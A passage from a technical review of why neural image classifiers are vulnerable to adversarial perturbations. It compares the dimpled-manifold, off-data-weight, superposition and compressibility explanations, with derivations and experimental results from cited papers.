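Codimension explains why errors off the data are hard to prevent. It does not explain why a network's boundary should come so close to the data in the first place. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed an answer. ("Manifold" here means the low-dimensional surface on which natural images lie.)

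Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network on clusters of red and blue points arranged like a chessboard on a flat sheet halfway up a box. The boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, rather than running between the colours in the vertical walls one might expect. It dipped just below the red clusters and rose just above the blue ones, forming shallow bulges that the researchers call dimples.

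They describe training as two phases. In the first, the boundary starts in a random position. Where it passes above the sheet, clusters of one colour are on the wrong side, and training pushes it down there. Where it passes below, training pushes it up at clusters of the other colour. Nearly all of these pushes are towards the sheet, so the boundary soon lies close to it. In the second phase, slight bends in the boundary are enough to put each cluster on the correct side, particularly if the score changes steeply with height. An attacker can then take a short vertical step through the nearest dimple into a region that the network labels "guacamole" but that contains no pictures of guacamole. This would explain why adversarial changes are tiny and look like noise.

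The evidence from real images is weaker. Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary while a network trained. The distance fell quickly at first and then fluctuated, which is consistent with the two phases. But it was already small before training began, so the measurement does not show that the boundary started far away and moved closer.

According to the model, adversarial training should deepen the dimples and force the boundary into sharper turns. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance and curvature of the boundary around CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images, but it also made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of ordinary images. This fits a boundary that has become less tilted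 better than one with deeper dimples. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had already conjectured that adversarial training removes this kind of tilt.

### Weights that training never changes

For one simple kind of network there is a proof that training leaves off-data directions alone. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a network with m hidden units,

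N(x) = u_1 max(0, w_1 · x) + … + u_m max(0, w_m · x),

where the sign of N(x) gives the class. (ReLU is the name of the function max(0, z).) Each u_i stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the vectors w_i. All the data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space.

For one training example x, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_i is a scalar multiple of x. Every training step therefore adds multiples of data points to w_i. Because data points have no component orthogonal to the subspace, the orthogonal component of w_i keeps its random initial value throughout training.

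That value is not small. Standard initialisation gives each coordinate of w_i a variance of 1/n, so the off-data part has a squared length of about (n − k)/n, which is close to 1 if the data fill few dimensions. If a share a of the hidden units is active at x (meaning that w_i · x is positive), their random off-data parts add up to a gradient of length about √(a(n − k)/n). The theorem guarantees at least

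√(a(n − k)/(2n))

with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−(n − k)/16).

If digit images with 784 pixels are confined to 32 dimensions and half the network's units are active, the off-data gradient is typically about 0.69 and almost certainly above 0.49. Where the network's output is 1, a step of about 1.4 should bring the output to zero, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant. An input whose coordinates are about 1 in size has a length of about 28, so the step is about 5 per cent of the input's length.

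A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that a real attack exists. Its length is at most

8√2 × |N(x)| × (1/b) × √(n/(n − k)),

where b is the number of active units that count towards the opposite class, divided by m. The last factor is about 3.2 if a tenth of the dimensions are off the data, 1.4 if half are, and 1.02 in the digit example. Once most dimensions are off the data, adding more barely shortens the attack, although it does become shorter relative to the input, whose length grows as √n. Apart from its sign and length, the same change works on every input.

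This second theorem requires a codimension of at least 32(m − 1) log(m²n). For 784-pixel inputs, that limits the network to three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their proof, and the result about gradients does not require it.

The analysis also suggests two remedies, smaller initial weights and weight decay. The off-data gradient is proportional to the size of the initial weights, so smaller weights reduce it. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, and fitting the data never increases the off-data parts again. In an experiment with a three-layer network and digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights made unrestricted attacks and off-data attacks harder but had almost no effect on attacks confined to the data.

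Weight decay has to be strong enough, or last long enough, to matter. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the off-data weights halve about every 14,000 steps. The digit classifier that Shamir and colleagues attacked had a step size of 0.01, a decay of 0.0001 and about 12,000 steps, so by the same formula its untrained weights would have shrunk by only about 1 per cent. (Researchers have reported the opposite effect of weight decay in vision transformers, a newer kind of image network.)

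The theorem differs most from practice in assuming that the data lie in an exactly flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10, which leaves 5 per cent spread over the other 2,856. Training does adjust weights in those other directions, but the adjustments may be slight or, as Tanay and Griffin suspected, may fit chance features of the training set. Whether a similar theorem holds for data on a curved manifold is an open problem.

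Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, later extended the result in some respects, covering both L2 and L-infinity attacks, again for two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that a larger gap between input and intrinsic dimension leaves accuracy on natural data unchanged but makes the network more vulnerable off the data. Because random weights can survive training, theorems about untrained networks are also somewhat relevant, such as the one in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*. For more realistic networks the evidence is experimental. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consistently found that attacks become easier as input dimension grows, but they could not determine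 whether this is due to the arrangement of the data or the design of the networks.

### Do attacks leave the data?

Several experiments seem to show directly that attacks leave the data at nearly a right angle. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two concentric circles in spaces with up to 500 extra dimensions and trained networks to separate them. With 500 extra dimensions, 93 per cent of attacks were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the data. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used images of letters from a generator they had built, so they knew which images counted as data. The closest generated image they found to each attacked letter was almost always the original letter.

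But random noise would pass these tests too. When the data occupy few of the dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to them. In the circles experiment, a random direction would be within 10 degrees of perpendicular more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the attacks were slightly less perpendicular than noise.

Shamir and colleagues compared their attacks with random directions. They approximated the surface of natural images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They divided the length of each attack by the length of the part that lies along this surface. They also ran attacks confined to the surface and compared their lengths with those of unrestricted attacks.

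| Images | Surface dimension / input dimension | Attack length ÷ on-data part | Same ratio for a random direction | Length of on-data attacks ÷ unrestricted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

Attacks favoured off-data directions more than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they clearly favoured directions along the data, which Shamir and colleagues attribute to digits being easy to separate with a linear classifier. A network equally sensitive in all directions would give roughly the values in the second-to-last column, so the last column is weaker support for the model than it appears. These results do not support the claim that gradients point especially strongly away from the data.

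The surface is also approximate. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, while their off-data attacks moved images by about 0.3. The attacks used only the surface's orientation, which may be more accurate than its position, but nobody has checked whether it is.

A more modest claim holds up, that networks are about as sensitive to off-data changes as to on-data ones, even though classifying natural images doesn't require sensitivity to off-data changes. Because there are so many more off-data directions, they account for most of an attack's effect. The on-data part of an attack produced only 8 per cent of the change in the scores on MNIST, 4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2 per cent on ImageNet.

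Some off-data directions are more useful to an attacker than others. Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues found 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from the first direction to the last, and the boundary was usually close in directions between these too. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) calculates a set of dangerous directions from the network's weights. Removing those directions from attacks cut their success rate from 28.01 to 9.20 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42 per cent. So many off-data directions lead to an error within a short distance, but they are concentrated in a part of input space that depends on what the network has learned, not just on the number of off-data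 dimensions.

### Errors on the data

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples that stay within the data distribution. They changed the generator's inputs instead of the pixels, so each result was still a properly formed version of the same letter, perhaps rotated or slightly different in shape. They found such examples, but these were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually involved larger changes to the pixels.

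As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error fell and on-data attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-data adversarial examples are test errors found by deliberate search, while ordinary attacks exploit something else. Their pixel budget of 0.3 was large and might have hidden some improvement, but on photographs of faces they also measured how large a change the attack needed and reached the same conclusion. These results are better evidence for the off-data view than the angles are. They also count against overfitting as the cause, since more data should have reduced overfitting.

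In the spheres experiment of Gilmer and colleagues, by contrast, the errors near ordinary points lay on the spheres themselves. The two results are compatible because the data differ. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, which leaves only one dimension off the data, and concentration of measure puts even rare errors close to a typical point. If the sphere were in 20 dimensions, the same formula would put the nearest error of a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy about 0.52 away instead of 0.10. Photographs have a low intrinsic dimension and are probably more like the 20-dimensional case. The circles are an extreme example. Their data are one-dimensional, and a network can classify them all correctly while still misclassifying points close to them.

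Salvatore and colleagues object that the off-data view cannot be the full explanation because on-data adversarial examples exist. They are right, but for standard networks the view may leave little unexplained. In experiments by Shamir and colleagues, on-data attacks on CIFAR-10 needed an average L2 change of 1.87, more than the 1.74 that the usual budget allows.

In adversarially trained networks, on-data errors may account for more of the attacks that still succeed, because the training makes small perturbations away from the data less effective. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* found that training against stronger attacks brought the remaining adversarial examples closer to the data.

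## The view that attacks exploit features sharing too few dimensions

Superposition concerns features that a network learns to represent, whereas the off-data view traces attacks to directions that training leaves alone. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so each feature adds a small false signal to the readings of others. Ordinary inputs contain few features at once, so the false signals stay small, but an attacker can change the input so that many of them add up in the same reading.

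If this view is right, vulnerability should grow with the number of features per dimension. More training data might not help, because even the best possible network for a task may use superposition, as *Toy Models of Superposition* points out.

### Why rare features can share a dimension

*Toy Models of Superposition* studies a small network that squeezes n feature values into m numbers and then reconstructs them. (Here n counts features, not pixels.) Each input is a list x of n values, most of them zero and the rest between 0 and 1. Every feature has a direction w_i in m dimensions, and the representation h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read feature i, the network takes the dot product of w_i with h, adds a constant b_i called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero:

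recovered x_i = max(0, w_i · h + b_i)

Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the squared difference between the original and recovered values.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest interesting case, which has two features and one dimension. The first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so h = x_1 − x_2, with no biases. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the two readings are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both outputs are correct. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both outputs are 0.

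Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. Both are present with probability p², and each then has a squared error of 1, so the average error is 2p². A network that stored only the first feature and always output zero for the second would have an average error of p. With p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features become rarer. This advantage depends on the ReLU. Without it, no readout from this single number could account for more than half of the variance in either feature, however rare they were.

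Networks learn such arrangements in training without anyone specifying them. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes networks with two dimensions and five features of differing importance. When all five features were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five as a pentagon.

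### Five features in two dimensions

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. The cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809. If the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the five readings are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309.

The ReLU removes the two negative readings, but features 2 and 5 still appear faintly present. Adding a bias of −0.309 to every reading reduces these false signals to zero. It also lowers the true reading to 0.691, which the network can correct by making its directions longer. With a length of about 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, the readings are exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest.

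The correction is exact only for a feature at full strength, since a feature with value 0.5 now has a reading of 0.28. The bias reduces errors on absent features but adds errors on weak ones. The trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* used a compromise, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

With directions of length 1, a bias of −0.309 is just large enough to cancel interference from one neighbour. This protection fails if features 2 and 5 are both present at full strength. Together they add 0.618 to the reading of feature 1, and 0.309 of that survives the bias, so the output for feature 1 is positive even when the feature is absent. If each feature is present in one input in 20, independently of the others, features 2 and 5 occur together in only one input in 400. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to avoid the error, but an attacker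 can produce the combination deliberately.

The attacker doesn't need to switch whole features on, either. Before the bias, the reading of feature 1 is

x_1 + 0.309 x_2 − 0.809 x_3 − 0.809 x_4 + 0.309 x_5.

The reading is a weighted sum, so the most effective change of a given L2 length e is proportional to the weights. It moves the reading by e times the length of the weight vector, which is √2.5, or about 1.58. Changing only the other four features can move the reading by √1.5 × e, or about 1.22e, through interference, whereas changing x_1 alone moves it by at most e.

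The attack can't lower x_3 and x_4 if they are already zero and values can't be negative. Raising only x_2 and x_5 then moves the reading by just 0.44e. The bias also still works when a reading is well below the threshold. If no feature is present and e is 0.1, the reading of feature 1 rises by at most 0.16, and the bias removes all of it. But if feature 2 is already present at full strength, the reading of feature 1 is exactly at the threshold, and the bias doesn't remove any further rise.

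### The general case

The same calculation works for any number of features. Suppose n features have directions of length 1, spread evenly across m dimensions. If the attacker changes the feature values by δ, the reading of feature i moves by the sum, over all j, of δ_j times the cosine of the angle between directions i and j. A change of length e can shift that reading by at most e times the square root of the sum of the squared cosines.

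To find that sum, rotate the space, as in the derivation of the 1/√d rule, so that its first axis lies along the direction of feature i. The first coordinate of every direction is then its cosine with feature i. The squares of each direction's coordinates add up to 1, so the squares for all n directions add up to n. Because the directions are spread evenly, each of the m axes has an equal share of this total, n/m. The share on the first axis is the sum we need, so the largest shift is

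e × √(n/m).

Feature i contributes 1 to the sum and the other features contribute n/m − 1. An attacker who leaves feature i alone can therefore still shift its reading by

e × √(n/m − 1).

The total shift is the square root of the sum of the two contributions' squares, not their sum. For the pentagon, n/m is 5/2, which gives 1.58 and 1.22 as before.

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, n/m is 5, and the squared cosines between feature i and the other 99 features sum to 4. The typical cosine between two features is then √(4/99), or about 0.2. If one other feature is present at full strength, it changes the reading of feature i by about 0.2, which a modest bias can remove. A coordinated change to all the other features moves the reading by twice the change's length, a gain of 2. A change of length 0.1 therefore has the same effect as fully switching on another feature, even though it alters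 a typical feature by only 0.01. A random change of the same length would typically move the reading by 0.02, because most of the contributions would cancel.

This resembles the argument that thousands of small pixel changes add up in a weighted sum. However, a linear classifier with many inputs could in principle give zero weight to the irrelevant ones, whereas training can't make all the cosines between feature directions zero once there are more features than dimensions.

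A better arrangement of the directions doesn't remove the problem either. Shi and colleagues give the standard lower limit on total overlap. The squared cosines, summed over all ordered pairs of different features, come to at least n(n − m)/m, and only evenly spread directions reach that minimum. The squared gain from unrelated features therefore averages at least n/m − 1 per feature. A network can give one feature a dimension to itself, but the others then have to share the remaining dimensions. Scaling down all the readings doesn't help, because the true signal shrinks by the same factor.

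### Testing the link

*Toy Models of Superposition* first linked superposition to adversarial examples experimentally. The researchers allowed L2 changes a tenth as long as the average input. They first tried gradient attacks, but these worked poorly when features were very rare, because about 99 per cent of the ReLU outputs were zero and had no gradient. They instead calculated the best attack on each feature from the overlaps and kept the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The derivation above predicts much the same, since the network's loss is a squared error and the square of the gain is n/m.

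Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was present, from every input to one in ten. Their main attack added a little noise to avoid the stuck outputs, then took one gradient step.

Gorton and Lewis measured superposition by features per dimension, which is the sum of the squares of all the weights in W divided by the number of dimensions. The sum roughly counts the represented features, because a represented feature has a direction of length about 1 and an ignored feature has one of length about 0. The printed formula divides by n, their symbol for the number of features, which is 100, but it should divide by the number of hidden dimensions, which is 20. *Toy Models of Superposition*, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*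 (Elimadi, 2026) and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) all use the number of hidden dimensions. With that divisor, a network that represented all 100 features would score about 5. Dividing by 100 would give it a score of about 1, which would wrongly suggest that no features share dimensions.

Vulnerability to the calculated attacks from the earlier work rose with superposition (correlation about 0.99). Vulnerability to the gradient attack also rose overall, but it dipped sharply when the features formed opposite pairs.

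Making features rarer changes the test inputs as well as the network, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, because inputs with fewer features leave fewer ReLU outputs open to attack. They also varied superposition without changing the data, by training networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given rarity, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

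This is useful support, but it doesn't show which change causes the other. Adversarial training reduces vulnerability directly, and lower superposition could be a side effect. It is also an inefficient way to remove superposition. In a brief trial, *Toy Models of Superposition* found that removing it completely required training on attack vectors 80 per cent as long as the input vector.

Elimadi repeated the experiment to find out how adversarial training reduces superposition, and found that the network stops representing some features altogether. The test covered only four levels of feature rarity, from a range chosen because the effect appears there consistently. A second test multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level, even where ordinary networks kept all 100.

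Elimadi interprets the weak features as the fragile but useful patterns that another theory of adversarial examples describes, but the set-up makes a simpler explanation likely. The attacks had a length of about 1, a tenth of the average input's length, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. An attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and ignoring such small values adds very little to the loss.

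### A task with a known right answer

These networks reconstruct their inputs, whereas adversarial examples are usually classification errors. Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which superposition is easy to control. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. An earlier version, from October 2025, is titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

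The input consists of k blocks of numbers, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network multiplies the input x by an encoder matrix W_e to get an m-dimensional representation h, then scores each class using that class's vector w. When m is smaller than k, the classes have to share dimensions. The networks still classified more than 95 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the true class, recalculated from the block sums, stayed the same.

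Suppose an attacker wants to move an input from class j to class k. The lead of k over j is (w_k − w_j) · h. A change δ to the input changes h by W_e δ, so it changes the lead by

(w_k − w_j) · W_e δ = [W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)] · δ,

where W_eᵀ is the transpose of the encoder, the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The vector in square brackets doesn't depend on δ. The dot product of a fixed vector with a vector of limited length is largest when the two point the same way (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The best change of L2 length ε is therefore

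δ = ε × W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) / ‖W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)‖,

where the double bars denote length.

Each entry of W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the dot product of one input coordinate's encoder direction with the difference between the two class vectors. In the trained networks, the encoder directions for a class's block lined up with that class's vector. The attack therefore changes the inputs of every class whose vector overlaps with w_k − w_j, including classes other than the true class and the target.

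In one of Stevinson and colleagues' examples, three classes share two dimensions. Each class has one input number, and the classes' vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). An input of (0, 1, 0) belongs to class 2 and gives scores of 0, 1 and 0.71. The best attack towards class 3 changes each input number in proportion to the dot product of that class's vector with (0.71, −0.29), the difference between the vectors for classes 3 and 2. These dot products are 0.71, −0.29 and 0.29, so the attack mostly raises the input for class 1, which is neither the true class nor the target. A change of length 0.36 is enough for a tie. The input is then about (0.31, 0.87, 0.13), which still clearly belongs to class 2, but classes 2 and 3 both score 0.96.

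With three dimensions, the vectors could be at right angles, and each class's score would equal its input. The shortest attack from class 2 to class 1 would then reach a tie at (0.5, 0.5, 0), where the correct answer is also a tie. The network's answer would change only when the correct answer did, so there would be no adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted changes with the attacks that projected gradient descent found. The average cosine between them was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions. With a bias and a ReLU added to the class scores, the averages for the two larger tasks were 0.96 and 0.92. An attack that estimated gradients from the network's outputs, without access to its weights, also came fairly close to the predictions on these two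 tasks, at 0.86 and 0.79.

This match is weaker evidence than it appears. In a linear network, W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the gradient of the lead at every input, so a gradient attack should find it whether or not the classes share dimensions. As Shi and colleagues note, the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The experiments that changed the amount of sharing are more informative. When each class had its own dimension, the networks learned vectors at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget tested. In another experiment, the researchers kept one class's vector at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts when the relevant dot products are zero.

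Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes and dimensions separately. With a budget of 0.2, robust accuracy was as follows.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, the figures are below 100 per cent even though these networks had no adversarial examples. This is probably because some inputs have two nearly equal sums, so a change within the budget can alter the true class as well. Such near-ties are more common with more classes, which might explain part of the fall along each row. They can't explain most of the fall, because six classes in two dimensions gave 31.0 per cent, while five classes in five dimensions gave 92.0 per cent.

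### Sufficient but not necessary

Few other explanations fit this task. In its simplest version, every input coordinate varies independently, so there are no off-data directions, and every coordinate is evidence for some class. A network with enough dimensions can also represent the correct rule exactly. The result therefore shows that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, since they appeared only when the classes had to share dimensions.

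For the same reason, we can infer little from the result about what would happen if each class in a photograph classifier had its own dimension. A standard CIFAR-10 network can have hundreds of dimensions in its last representation for only ten classes, yet its robust accuracy is close to zero. A lack of dimensions for the classes therefore doesn't explain its vulnerability, though superposition among other features or in earlier layers might contribute.

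Superposition isn't necessary for adversarial vulnerability, either. The linear digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues has only one direction, so it has no overlapping directions, yet their attack fooled it almost every time. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is also vulnerable without any sharing of dimensions.

Another gap is that the toy networks receive their features directly as inputs, so an attacker can raise one feature by 0.01 and lower another by 0.01. In an image network, features such as fur or wheels are computed from pixels through many layers, and the attacker controls only the pixels. The gain of √(n/m) applies to changes in feature values. It doesn't determine how large a pixel change would be needed to produce them, or whether any small change would do. Gorton and Lewis suggest that false signals in one layer become inputs to the next, so errors accumulate with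 depth. This is plausible, but their toy model has only one representation, so it can't be used to test the idea. Stevinson and colleagues later looked for the predicted pattern in trained image networks, where the results are necessarily less direct.

Researchers who favour the theory disagree about how much it explains. Gorton and Lewis think that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they can't measure how much it contributes without a way to change superposition in real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* is more cautious and notes that other compelling explanations don't involve superposition. This caution seems right on the toy evidence alone, because a network small enough to isolate one cause can't be used to measure how much that cause matters among several.

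### Why the amount of superposition is not enough

Even in toy models, the number of features per dimension doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is. Stevinson and colleagues found a robust accuracy of 31.0 per cent in networks with two dimensions and 59.0 per cent in networks with five, though both had three classes per dimension. They attribute the difference to the larger networks' greater capacity.

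The arrangement of the directions matters too. Changing the third vector in the three-class example from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.71, −0.71) leaves the number of classes, the number of dimensions and the sum of the squared overlaps the same, so measuring the amount of superposition would not distinguish the two networks. But the input (0, 1, 0) now withstands changes of up to length 0.50, compared with 0.36 before. The closest wrong answer also changes, to class 1, and the attack works mainly by raising the input for class 3.

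Crowding can also be uneven. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions, with half of them in 5 dimensions and the other half in the remaining 15. If the features were spread evenly, at five per dimension, the formula above would give a gain of 2.2 for each. Here the gain is √10, or 3.2, for the crowded half and 1.8 for the rest, so an attacker can gain more by targeting the crowded half.

The formula doesn't explain the dip in vulnerability that Gorton and Lewis saw in networks that arrange 40 features as opposite pairs in 20 dimensions. Those features are evenly spread, so the formula gives the same gain, √2, as for any other even arrangement of that size. The obvious candidate for the cause is the ReLU, which the formula leaves out. In an opposite pair, each feature receives interference from only one other, and that interference is always negative, so raising other features can't make an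 absent feature appear. In a less orderly arrangement, small positive overlaps with many features can add up and make one appear. Gorton and Lewis leave the dip as an open question, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Adversarially trained networks were also more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of interference are less vulnerable than others. Elimadi's results give this some support, because the features that remained after adversarial training were mostly in nearly opposite pairs.

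How a network arranges its features depends partly on its training data. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, features that occurred together tended to have directions at right angles, while features that never occurred together tended to have opposite directions. Both arrangements keep errors low on natural inputs, but an attack can activate two features together that natural inputs never combine. Networks trained on different datasets could therefore have the same number of features per dimension but quite different weaknesses.

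Even the amount of superposition is hard to measure in larger networks. In the toy networks, the sum of squared weights is a fair count of the represented features only because their directions have lengths close to 1. Bereska and colleagues point out that in other networks, multiplying the weights by a constant changes the sum arbitrarily, and the true features are unknown. They instead trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then calculated an effective number of features from each direction's share of the total activity. This number is larger when activity is spread more evenly.

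By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features while making networks more robust. The number tended to rise when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and it fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. Bereska and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The results do contradict the prediction that robust networks always represent fewer features. They are weaker evidence against the idea that interference helps attackers, because the measure counts the directions in use and ignores the angles between them. A network could represent more features and still become more robust if it arranged them so that fewer false signals could add up.

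## The view that compression makes a few directions oversensitive

Compression could also do harm by making a layer respond unevenly. A layer is easy to compress if nearly all of its response comes from a few directions or neurons, because a designer can delete the rest with little loss. But an attacker who pushes along one of the remaining strong directions gets a large effect from a small change. On this view, the harm comes from the uneven response, whether or not the features overlap.

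### Singular values as stretch factors

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, usually of a different length. If we apply the matrix to every vector of length 1, the outputs form an ellipsoid, and the distances from its centre to the ends of its axes are the matrix's singular values. Each singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches a change in a particular input direction. The largest is the most that the matrix can stretch a perturbation from an attacker who is limited in L2 norm.

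A four-by-four matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same Frobenius norm as one with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0). This norm, a common measure of a matrix's total size, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is 2 for both. The first matrix preserves the length of every input, while the second doubles any change in one direction and erases changes in the other three. A random input of length 1 has, on average, a quarter of its squared length in each direction, so the second matrix gives outputs with an average squared length of 4 × 1/4 = 1, the same as the first. Random noise therefore affects the two about equally, but the best attack has twice the effect on the second. In a layer with 400 directions, the best attack could have up to √400 = 20 times the effect it would have on a layer with the same norm and equal singular values.

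Concentration helps the attacker only if images lie less in the strong directions than attacks do. If an image of length 1 is spread evenly over the four directions, both matrices give it a representation of length 1, but an attack of length 0.1 moves that representation by 0.1 under the even matrix and by 0.2 under the concentrated one. If the image lies entirely in the strong direction, the concentrated matrix gives it a representation of length 2, so the same attack changes it by 10 per cent, as it does under the even matrix.

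For L-infinity attacks, the worst case depends on individual neurons. Each row of the matrix holds one neuron's weights, and the attack can change that neuron's value by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as with a linear classifier's score. In a matrix with four rows of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), each row has a sum of 2. A matrix with one row of (1, 1, 1, 1) and three rows of zeros has the same Frobenius norm, but its largest sum is 4.

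### From one layer to a network

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a general theory. In the paper, a list of numbers is compressible if setting all but its k largest entries to zero removes only a small share ε of its total. A matrix has spectral compressibility if its singular values are compressible, and neuron compressibility if the sums of absolute weights in its rows are. A designer can replace the matrix with a low-rank one in the first case and prune (delete) whole neurons in the second.

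The theory also needs a measure of how unequal the k largest entries are. This is the spread β, defined so that the k-th largest entry is 1 − β times the largest. For a matrix with h singular values,

largest singular value ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × (√h / k) × Frobenius norm.

The bound follows from two facts about the sum of the k largest singular values. The sum is at least k(1 − β) times the largest singular value, because each of the k values is at least (1 − β) times the largest. It also equals (1 − ε) times the sum of all h singular values, which is at most √h times the Frobenius norm.

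For the even matrix, with k = 4, the bound gives 1, which is exact. For the lopsided one, with k = 1, it gives 4, although the true value is 2. A more basic problem is that this is an upper limit, and a rising limit doesn't force the quantity below it to rise. A second result, which Barsbey and colleagues put in an appendix, is better support for their argument:

largest singular value ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) × Frobenius norm.

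This gives exactly 1 and 2 for the two matrices. If the singular values of a few directions make up nearly all of the total, the worst-case stretch has to be large unless the weights as a whole shrink. But with 400 singular values, the formula guarantees nothing unless the k largest make up more than 95 per cent of the total.

The stretches of two successive layers multiply in full only if the first layer's output lies along the direction to which the second is most sensitive. Suppose each layer has singular values (2, 0, 0, 0), so the first layer's output lies along a single line. If that line matches the second layer's sensitive direction, the total stretch is 4. If the two are 60 degrees apart, the total is 2, and if they are at a right angle, the second layer erases the change. Barsbey and colleagues therefore multiply the layers' bounds by alignment terms, which are at most 1 and also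 allow for the ReLUs between layers. The product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can lengthen any change to its input. For a two-class network, the average loss under attack exceeds the ordinary loss by at most the budget times this constant times the size of the final layer's weights.

They tested the bound on networks with two hidden layers of 300 neurons, trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. As they varied the rank of the layers, the bound closely tracked the increase in loss under attack (correlation 0.947) but was about ten times too high. The alignment between layers didn't change consistently with compressibility, so the increase came mainly from the stretch within layers.

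### Making networks compressible on purpose

Barsbey and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 400 neurons, adding a penalty on the sum of the singular values (the nuclear norm). This penalty favours a few large singular values over many moderate ones. Because it also shrinks the weights, which would confound the comparison, the researchers reset the layer's Frobenius norm to a fixed value at every step. As the penalty increased, the network became easier to compress and its robust accuracy fell sharply. Attacks lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions and changed the representation by a larger fraction of its length.

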